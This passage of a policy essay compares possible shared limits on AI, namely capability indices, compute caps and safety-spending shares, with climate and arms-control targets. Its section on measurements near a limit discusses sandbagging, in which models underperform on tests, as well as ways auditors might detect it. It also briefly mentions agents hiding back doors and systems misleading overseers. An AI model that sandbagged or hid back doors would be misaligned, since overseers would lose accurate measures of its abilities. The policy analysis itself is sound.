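On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a sharpness of 0.1, the formula gives scores of 27% for a model at 140, 50% for a model at 150, and 73% for a model at 160. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their tests.

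AI Futures Project, which proposed the monthly risk limit discussed in the previous section, would use an index like this to regulate AI companies. Under its plan, the US government would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computation to serving customers and to safety research, and would adjust the shares according to measured capabilities. The team suggests using this index or a similar one, perhaps narrowed to dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. Some of the benchmarks would be private to make cheating harder, and auditors would see results for unreleased models.

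The index could also serve directly as a ceiling. One version of the plan would allow companies to use a model in AI research only if it scored below a set level. But the team doubts that the United States could hold that level constant on its own unless the level was fairly high.

The index would be useful as a collective goal because outsiders calculate it and update it as new models appear. Its main weakness is that it measures general ability. Two models with the same value could differ greatly in what they know about viruses, and the index does not measure safeguards. Its units are also a convention. Adding 50 to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and new benchmarks can shift the estimates for old models. Temperature scales are conventions too, but scientists can link a degree of warming to coral loss and sea level, while nobody has shown how a ten-point rise in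 the index affects the chance of a catastrophe.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different scale on 22 November 2026, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word or word fragment that actually appeared, and so on through all N of them. On OpenAI's test data GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When the company reached a model at about 0.76, it began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the figures follow the formula above, the typical probability given to the right answer rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50%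 at 0.70.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until researchers reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This proposal is closer to the Paris temperature goal than anything else a leading AI company has proposed, because developers would share both a quantity to measure and a limit on it. They would also be able to see a limit approaching.

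OpenAI tests on its own internal code, however, so other companies cannot reproduce its figures. Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different data, that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that nobody knows the lowest value a model can reach. He also noted that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build something much more dangerous. The report of his proposal mentions no other developer that had agreed to it.

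Another option is a limit that doesn't require measuring capability. AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model then couldn't immediately help build its successor, and three successive generations, each built with help from the one before, would take at least 27 months. The public might also use a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society time to react. The team expects the rule to slow progress most if AI could otherwise improve itself quickly, so people who doubt that it will should expect to give up little by accepting the rule.

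The rule requires auditors to decide what counts as AI research and when a model has finished training, which is awkward if the developer keeps updating it. More importantly for a stocktake, the rule limits how fast AI advances but sets no level at which it should stop. The permitted capability rises every month, nine months behind the best model.

### Measurements near the limit

A ceiling matters most when models are close to it, which is where tests have been least reliable. METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. If governments had set the ceiling at 40 hours, about a working week, the model would have been under it by the first estimate and over it by the other two.

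Part of the difficulty is that a test distinguishes between models only while they fail some of it. On the example benchmark above, a model at 190 would score 98.2% and a model at 200 would score 99.3%. This ten-point gain adds about one percentage point, compared with 23 in the middle of the scale, and a few badly written questions could hide it. Evaluators then need harder tests, which are slow and expensive to produce.

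A model's measured capability also depends on the software around it. ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. Astra solved 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Both results are legitimate, but the first is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the second is closer to what a skilled user could get from Astra.

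A safety limit should be based on the higher figure, because an attacker would use the best tools available. But the highest score so far may not be the highest possible. A model could be below the ceiling at release and exceed it a year later, after someone wrote better software for it. By then, its weights might be on thousands of computers.

Companies could also make models look weaker than they are, and a ceiling would give them a reason to. AI Futures Project expects that some might train models to underperform on tests of AI research, a practice known as sandbagging. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, since a model that already has an ability should improve much faster than one that lacks it. Auditors could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging.

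These checks seem sensible for American companies with auditors inside them. They would be much harder to apply between rival governments, since each would have to let the other's auditors retrain its best models and read its research records. Models may also underperform without anyone telling them to, as the earlier evidence on models that recognise tests suggests. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the risks it was still working out how to evaluate.

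Even an honest developer with good tests may not know whether it has crossed a capability ceiling. For 25 days, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and then it concluded that it was. A treaty would have to specify what happens during such a period. If developers may continue until someone proves a breach, the ceiling will usually take effect too late, but if they must stop until they can prove compliance, a badly designed test could halt safe work for months.

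A stricter burden of proof would not solve the timing problem. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have misused or stolen it. Governments have therefore used training compute as a substitute, which developers can estimate before training begins.

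## Compute caps as a shared limit

Of all the quantities in AI, computation most resembles emissions. It takes place on physical chips that somebody owns, and an inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they are and how long they ran can work out the total:

FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds

An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, borrow an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that governments can find it, withhold it and count it.

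A few companies also control the supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print them, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. It also reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments with inspectors and sales records should be able to locate more.

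### What a limit can apply to

A cap per training run limits how much compute any developer can use on one model. A national cap would limit a country's total AI computation, as a national climate target limits its total emissions. A trigger threshold requires a developer that crosses it to report to a regulator, test the model or accept an audit, but it doesn't prohibit anything.

The national total looks most like a climate target but would probably be the least useful of these. If all 20.2 million chips ran at the speed of an H100, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what it took to train GPT-4, in about eight minutes. No network could join them all, but a country with 1% of them would need only 14 hours. A total low enough to prevent one dangerous training run would therefore prevent nearly all everyday use of AI. It would also count a million small runs the same as one enormous run,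 although only the enormous one produces a more capable model.

Some proposals limit the speed of a set of chips instead. One of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets the maximum at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s, and bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer at the speed limit would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre proposes the same ban with a speed limit ten times higher, which cuts that time to under four months.

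### The European trigger

The best-known compute threshold for regulation is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than regulators presume, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk.

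*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had asked it to. The Commission must by law adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but the direction depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as developers build larger ones, while a cap meant to hold danger constant has to fall as developers learn to do more with less compute.

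### A draft ban and a conditional treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would cap compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task could cause human extinction.

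Their draft would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP alone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025 developers had already built 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, so the draft would cap the number of such models rather than prevent them. Governments would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into monitored sites and give an international technical body a register of these clusters, updated every 90 days.

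The head of that body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could bring back a looser cap by withholding approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar treaty on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a 15-member council that decides by majority. No single country could block a tighter cap under that system, but the United States and China may be less willing to join it for that reason. The website's numbers are meant "only as guesses".

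Scholefield and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, the developer's security and its management, with tests during and after training. If government AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The proposal doesn't specify a number for the threshold, so the institutes would choose it, decide how to count compute, and revise both.

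That omission is understandable given how much the proposed numbers vary. The earlier proposals in the table come from a review by Scholefield and colleagues and include those of Miotti and Akash Wasil and of Robert Trager and colleagues. The later ones come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten and include a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Law or proposal | Scrutiny starts (FLOP) | Ban starts (FLOP) |
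|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10²¹ | 10²⁴, except in a joint international laboratory |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | 10²⁴ | none |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | none | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The proposals differ by a factor of 10,000 on how much compute should trigger scrutiny, and by a factor of 1,000 on how much should be banned. Miotti's threshold for scrutiny rose 10,000-fold in two years, even though algorithmic progress over that time was a reason to lower it. Climate negotiators also disagreed about their limit, but 1.5 and 2 °C are close together, and scientists could tell them what each would mean for coral reefs.

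### How a fixed cap erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount they need falls by a factor g each year, a fixed cap C permits, after t years, as much ability as

C × gᵗ

would have bought at the start. At three times a year, the cap permits 9 times as much effective compute after two years. At six times a year, it permits 36 times as much. The table applies this to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its last two columns show how low the limit would have to go to keep permitted ability constant, and how soon 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could reach that lower limit.

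| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years (FLOP) | Cap that would hold ability constant (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

The last row is an actual estimate. Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that published figures range from 3 to 60 times a year. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft and has no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in it.

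Researchers get such different figures partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, separates the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability from the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Even by the second measure alone, progress varied sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year, with a median of about 0.4.

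The rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. Most of the measured gain at 2023 scale came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so an average rate depends heavily on whether the period includes such a change. The smaller gain in small runs also suggests that a cap well below the frontier might erode more slowly than frontier figures imply, though nobody has tested this at 10²⁴ FLOP.

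Some estimates count only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after pre-training add another factor of three a year. Combined with the factor of three from pre-training, that makes 9 times a year, or 81 times in two years.

As a compute cap erodes, cheating also becomes easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later and around 120 after four years. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s, mainly from their cooling equipment, whereas 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. Those 100 chips also draw no more power than many ordinary businesses.

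MIRI proposes banning the research that causes the erosion. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it, few enough for governments to check through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". A single discovery could also defeat the cap with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. Barnett acknowledges that AI systems that can do the research themselves would be even harder to police.

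### Computation after training

A developer can also make a model more capable without crossing a training threshold, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass would take perhaps only 10²⁴ if it could do much more work on each question. Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none imposes a duty on inference, the computation spent running a finished model.

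*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to count both by adding weighted logarithms:

score = a × log(training FLOP) + b × log(inference FLOP)

A score that combines training and inference compute is a better guide to what a model can do than training compute alone, but nobody has agreed on how to weight the two. With equal weights, a developer could train with a hundredth of the compute and keep the same score by using a hundred times more inference. Users also decide how much inference to use long after training ends, so a regulator could not calculate the final score in advance.

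Compute caps also leave a gap for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit on further training. Most ordinary fine-tuning of a model that size would therefore be allowed.

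Extending the cap to inference would be much harder than capping training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. He thinks that reaching dangerous ability through inference might still take large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That is plausible for the longest computations, but less so as models need less compute to run. Ansari rated 20 techniques for monitoring or controlling inference and found commercial versions of the underlying technology for 15. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a capable state running the model itself, the case that would most worry the parties to a treaty.

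### What a FLOP limit is worth

A compute cap has no equivalent of the temperature limit from which a carbon budget is calculated. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale" of training would produce dangerous abilities. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, which they judged safe, and left some margin for better algorithms. Nordhaus reasoned similarly in 1975 when he based his temperature limit on the range of past climates. Climate scientists later found a stable ratio between cumulative CO2 emissions and warming, but the ratio between FLOP and ability changes every year, and the ratio between ability and harm is unknown.

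*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest against a threshold written into law and left unchanged. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which provides for revision and tries to stop algorithmic progress, though few governments would now accept the sacrifices involved.

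Defenders of caps justify them without claiming that compute measures risk. Scher and colleagues call compute "an available proxy" for the abilities they would rather limit. Scholefield and colleagues treat a threshold as an "initial filter" for deciding which models auditors should examine. Barnett defends caps as a way to keep options open. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy, because the files of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte. If governments wait until they are sure of the danger, a cap may come too late.

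How much a cap would delay AI progress depends on what can still grow under it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the physical compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, effective compute grows about 13.5 times a year and takes 1.8 years to increase 100-fold. If governments froze the size of the largest runs and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, that increase would take 4.2 years, a delay of 2.4 years. Including the threefold yearly improvement after pre-training shortens the delay to about ten months. That could still be valuable if governments and researchers used the time well, but neither a cap nor a minimum share of compute for safety research would ensure that they did.

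Arms control offers a precedent for limits of this kind. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, though they had no formula linking the size of a test to the chance of war. MIRI's researchers cite that treaty in support of their own cap. The comparison is fair as far as compliance goes, but a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model as algorithms improve, while the energy of a 150-kiloton explosion stays the same.

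## Targets for the share of resources spent on safety

A compute cap gives developers more time to work on safety but doesn't require them to use it that way. An effort ratio would require them to devote a fixed share of their money, staff or computation to safety. Governments could agree on a share without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, so this may be the easiest collective goal to write down. But it covers only inputs, so developers could meet it every year while the danger grew.

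### A third of research, or a quarter of compute

A week before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2023). No country then had broad rules on AI safety (Insurance Journal, 2023), so companies would have had to adopt the share voluntarily.

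Developers can often make a model more capable by making it bigger, but Bengio and colleagues did not expect this to solve safety problems, such as getting honest answers from a system that can mislead its overseers. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and thought more research might bring progress because so few people had tried. They did not calculate how much research would be enough. They called spending a third of resources on safety "comparable" to what developers spend on capabilities, although it would leave room to spend twice as much on capabilities.

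The same month, scientists from China and the West held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). In their statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they ask leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research "in at least the same proportion". Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in both efforts, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The Chinese signatures are still useful to anyone who wants an international target.

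AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute rather than money. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money while reducing the compute available for capability research. It would need its own rules, because a company could have an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data back.

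The team would start the safety floor at about 5% and raise it as auditors learned to enforce it. At that level, little would go wrong if companies secretly spent the whole share on capabilities. The team admits that constant shares would provide most of the extra time while models were still fairly weak, although the time would be more useful later, when the danger was greater and AI could help with safety research.

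### An economic case for spending more

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) derives the share of resources to spend on safety from the value people place on their own lives. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones points out that at that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

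In the model, people choose how much income to give up now to lower the chance that AI kills everyone about ten years later. The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the chance of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious guesses are 1% for δ, 0.01 for η, and 180 for V, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplied together they give 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

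Jones then ran a fuller version of the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Without counting future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

The model's weak point is its assumption about how much spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the best amount to spend would be zero. The model is a good argument for the world to spend much more if its assumptions are roughly right. Spending 1% of GDP would come to about $850 a year for every American. Governments would still have to decide who pays, and Jones ends by asking whether they should tax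 AI chips.

### What companies promised and what one of them measured

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total compute as the total grew. If the total doubled every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's compute spending grew in the year to mid-2026, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total after two years and 0.08% after four.

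OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not publish accounts of its compute, so outsiders could not measure the shortfall.

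The best current figure for a leading company comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also notes that some safety research depends more on people than on compute, so a compute share can understate the effort. Gan is more sceptical, because the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it plans compute as one pool, not by workload.

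These shares are hard to compare because each is a fraction of something different.

| Proposal or measurement | What counts as safety | Share of what | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third call, 2023 | Safety and ethical use, including work on bias | AI R&D budgets | at least 33% |
| OpenAI pledge, 2023 | Control of AI much smarter than people | Compute secured by July 2023 | 20% over four years |
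| Jones's model, 2025 | Anything that lowers the risk of extinction | GDP | at least 1% a year in most runs |
| AI Futures floor, 2026 | Research published by default | All of a company's compute | 25% |
| Anthropic's measurement, 2026 | Work that advances safety more than capability | Compute used for AI research | about 6% |

A target of a quarter of all compute is much stricter than a target of a third of research. Under the AI Futures plan, 30% of compute would not serve customers, and safety would get 25% of all compute, which is 83% of research compute. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. If research had taken the other 73%, safety's 6% share of research would have been about 4% of the company's total.

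### Research that counts as both

Companies that agreed on a denominator could still disagree about which spending counts as safety. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a month. It spends 6 on work that only makes models safer, 80 on work that only makes them more capable, and 14 on training a model that checks code written by other models. The checker can catch an AI agent that hides a back door in the company's software. It can also grade the agent's practice answers during training, which makes the agent a better programmer.

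The company's safety share is 6% if it counts the checker as capability research, 13% if it splits it evenly between the two, and 20% if it counts it as safety research. A company that had promised 20% could therefore keep its promise by relabelling one project. Anthropic used the strictest of these rules and classed compute as capability work when it advanced both aims equally, so another company with the same projects could report a higher share.

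Real projects have been just as ambiguous. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models on human ratings of their answers, partly as a safety technique, and it later helped make ChatGPT popular. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a similar mixture, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate the parts because companies know far more about their own work than regulators do.

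The team would have auditors check whether the company has published the research, without judging what it was for. If the company in the example put its checker in the safety allocation, it would have to publish the code and the results. It would pay for all the compute while its competitors got the same improvement free, so a company that wanted an advantage would have no reason to do its capability research under that allocation. With prior approval, the company could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and its safety researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability gain was published.

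Publication would make some of the research less useful. The checker would be most valuable if the company tested it on its best models and production code, which it would not want rivals to see. The company might test the checker on older systems instead and learn less about the models that matter most. Publication would also let developers in countries without a safety floor use any capability gains.

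Publication also would not stop safety research from improving capabilities. For its forecasts, the team assumed that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. Since the plan leaves only 5% for capability research, this would double the effective amount of that research. The team also considers letting companies keep their safety research private, with auditors estimating how much it improves each company's models and adjusting the floor to match. That would require the difficult judgements that mandatory publication avoids.

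### Two older ratios

Governments have set targets for defence and foreign aid spending as a share of national income for decades. NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend 2% of GDP on defence. European members were then spending slightly less than that on average, so the target reflected existing budgets more than any estimate of what their defence required. In 2014 NATO's leaders promised to move towards 2% within a decade. Only the United States, Britain and Greece spent that much that year.

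In 2021, fewer than ten NATO members met the alliance's target of spending 2% of GDP on defence. The number climbed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO expected every member with armed forces to reach 2% in 2025. The war and American pressure probably did more to raise spending than the target did, though the target gave Washington a simple figure to press for.

The rich countries' target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income, has a more scientific origin and a worse record. In the 1960s the economist Jan Tinbergen estimated how much outside capital poor countries would need to reach a chosen rate of growth. An international commission based the 0.7% figure on this line of work in 1969, and the UN General Assembly adopted it the next year. In 2005 the economists Michael Clemens and Todd Moss repeated the original method with current data and got 0.01% of rich countries'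 income for the poorest countries. They wanted to show that governments had kept the target long after the reasoning behind it no longer held, not to recommend giving that little.

In 2024, only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the UN's 1970 target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Rich donors averaged about 0.33%. Britain met the target from 2013 to 2020 and wrote it into law, but then cut aid to 0.5%, and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3% to pay for defence.

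Countries have stretched both definitions. In 2015 Britain began counting war pensions and some UN peacekeeping costs as defence. NATO's rules allowed this, and it helped keep Britain above 2%. In 2025 the alliance adopted a target of 5% by 2035, of which up to 1.5 points can go to related spending such as infrastructure, and Italian ministers suggested counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily. Aid rules let donors count the cost of housing refugees at home for the first year. Germany reached 0.7% for the first time in 2016, largely because of money it spent at home on refugees.

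A ratio can also rise because its denominator shrinks. Greece cut its defence budget during its debt crisis but stayed above 2% of GDP, partly because its economy had shrunk by about a quarter. An AI company could raise its safety share by cutting capability research, which would be welcome, or by moving that research to a subsidiary outside the agreement. NATO and the OECD, which keeps the aid statistics, use written definitions and have staff who collect every country's figures. Safety research is harder to define than a tank or a vaccine, and AI developers have neither written definitions nor staff to collect the figures.

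### What reviewers could learn from a ratio

With a common definition and auditors inside the companies, a stocktake could check whether developers were keeping their promises, which was impossible with OpenAI's promise. Each year, it could also show whether the share was rising and which companies were free-riding, without waiting for a catastrophe to test anyone's estimate of the risk.

A spending target would not show whether the research was working. NATO can partly check whether its members' spending is working because it also assigns each member forces to supply. When Spain refused the new spending target in 2025, it claimed that it could supply its forces for 2.1% of GDP, while NATO's secretary-general thought Spain would need to spend 3.5%. In time, officials can count the brigades and aircraft and see who was right. AI developers have no equivalent list of safety results to deliver.

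Gan shows how much could depend on how well safety research works. Gan's model starts from the 75% chance of takeover in AI Futures Project's unregulated case and assumes that a company developing AI at full speed spends 5% of its compute on safety. Gan raised the share to 14.5% by taking compute from customers, then varied how well the research worked. The chance of catastrophe was 31% if the research was 50% more productive than in the baseline, and 77% if its findings carried over only partly to stronger models. These probabilities follow from assumed figures, but reviewers who saw only the 14.5% share could not have told the two cases apart.

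The timing of safety spending also matters. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowered the chance of catastrophe in Gan's baseline from 75% to about 58%. At the same total cost to customers, the best schedule Gan found that left capability research untouched lowered it to 51%. That schedule began with more than a third of compute on safety and fell to 5% by the time AI was halfway to the endpoint, because early findings protect at every later stage. Reviewers who arrived after the halfway point would see a company spending 5% on safety, and would need its records from the start to know that it had reduced risk more than a rival still spending 14.8%.

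## Regimes that review progress without a single physical measure

A company could keep its promise on safety spending every year and still be unable to show that AI had become safer. Governments have the same difficulty when they meet at fixed intervals to review their progress on climate adaptation, poverty reduction, nature conservation, nuclear disarmament and reactor safety, none of which has a single physical measure. Some of these reviews reach firm conclusions anyway, and others reach almost none.

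### Adaptation, the Paris goal without a unit

Adaptation is the best comparison with temperature because both goals belong to the same treaty and the same countries assess them in the same stocktake. Outlook India's *COP31 2026* (2026) explains why the parties cannot measure resilience, the aim of Article 7, as they measure emissions. Risks differ from place to place, so a coastal town threatened by rising seas needs different help from a farming region in a long drought. Completing a project also does not show that it works, since a flood warning system may not reach everyone at risk, and some people who receive the alert may be unable to leave. Counting deaths is not much better over short periods, because a year with few flood deaths may have been a dry year.

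For six years after Paris, the parties did little to define the adaptation goal, according to Hindustan Times' *At stake this COP31*. In 2021 they began a two-year programme to work out what it should mean in practice, and in Dubai in 2023 they adopted the UAE Framework for Global Climate Resilience, which has 11 targets for 2030. Seven cover water, food, health, ecosystems, infrastructure, livelihoods and cultural heritage. The other four cover the steps of assessing risks, planning, carrying out the plans and monitoring the results.

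The seven themed targets mostly have adverbs where the temperature goal has a number. For example, countries are to reduce water scarcity caused by climate change "significantly". The other four targets are easier to check, because under them every country is to have something in place, such as a national adaptation plan.

The parties then spent two more years choosing indicators from about 10,000 candidates. A group of 78 UN-appointed experts narrowed these to 100 by September 2025, and two months later negotiators at the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, agreed on 59. Some countries objected that the final text came out late and that negotiators had changed the experts' list. Panama called the result a "rough draft" that erased two years of expert work. *Considerations for the Belem Addis Vision on Adaptation* (2026), by the US climate policy think tank C2ES, reports that several parties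 recorded reservations about both the process and the substance.

The parties agreed on 59 indicators, and each country chooses which ones to report. In the text published by UNFCCC, they ruled out using the indicators to compare countries or to decide who gets funding. They also made it a condition that the indicators create no new "benchmarks or evaluation criteria", so nobody defines what level of performance is good enough. These terms protect developing countries from donors who might withhold money over poor results. Another clause protects donors by stating that the indicators create no financial obligations or liability.

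They also had no common way of collecting the data. An OECD working paper of May 2026, as Outlook India describes it, found that the Belém decision sets no standard methods and that many definitions still need technical work. If one country counted everyone within range of a siren as protected by flood warnings, while another counted only the people who received the last alert, reviewers could not add the two figures, and the country with the worse warning system might report the higher one.

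To fix this, the parties set up the Belém–Addis vision, a two-year process that ends in November 2027 at the climate conference in Addis Ababa. Climate Action Network's *Understanding the Belém–Addis vision* describes two tracks. Countries test the indicators in their own plans and reports, and UN technical bodies improve the definitions and methods.

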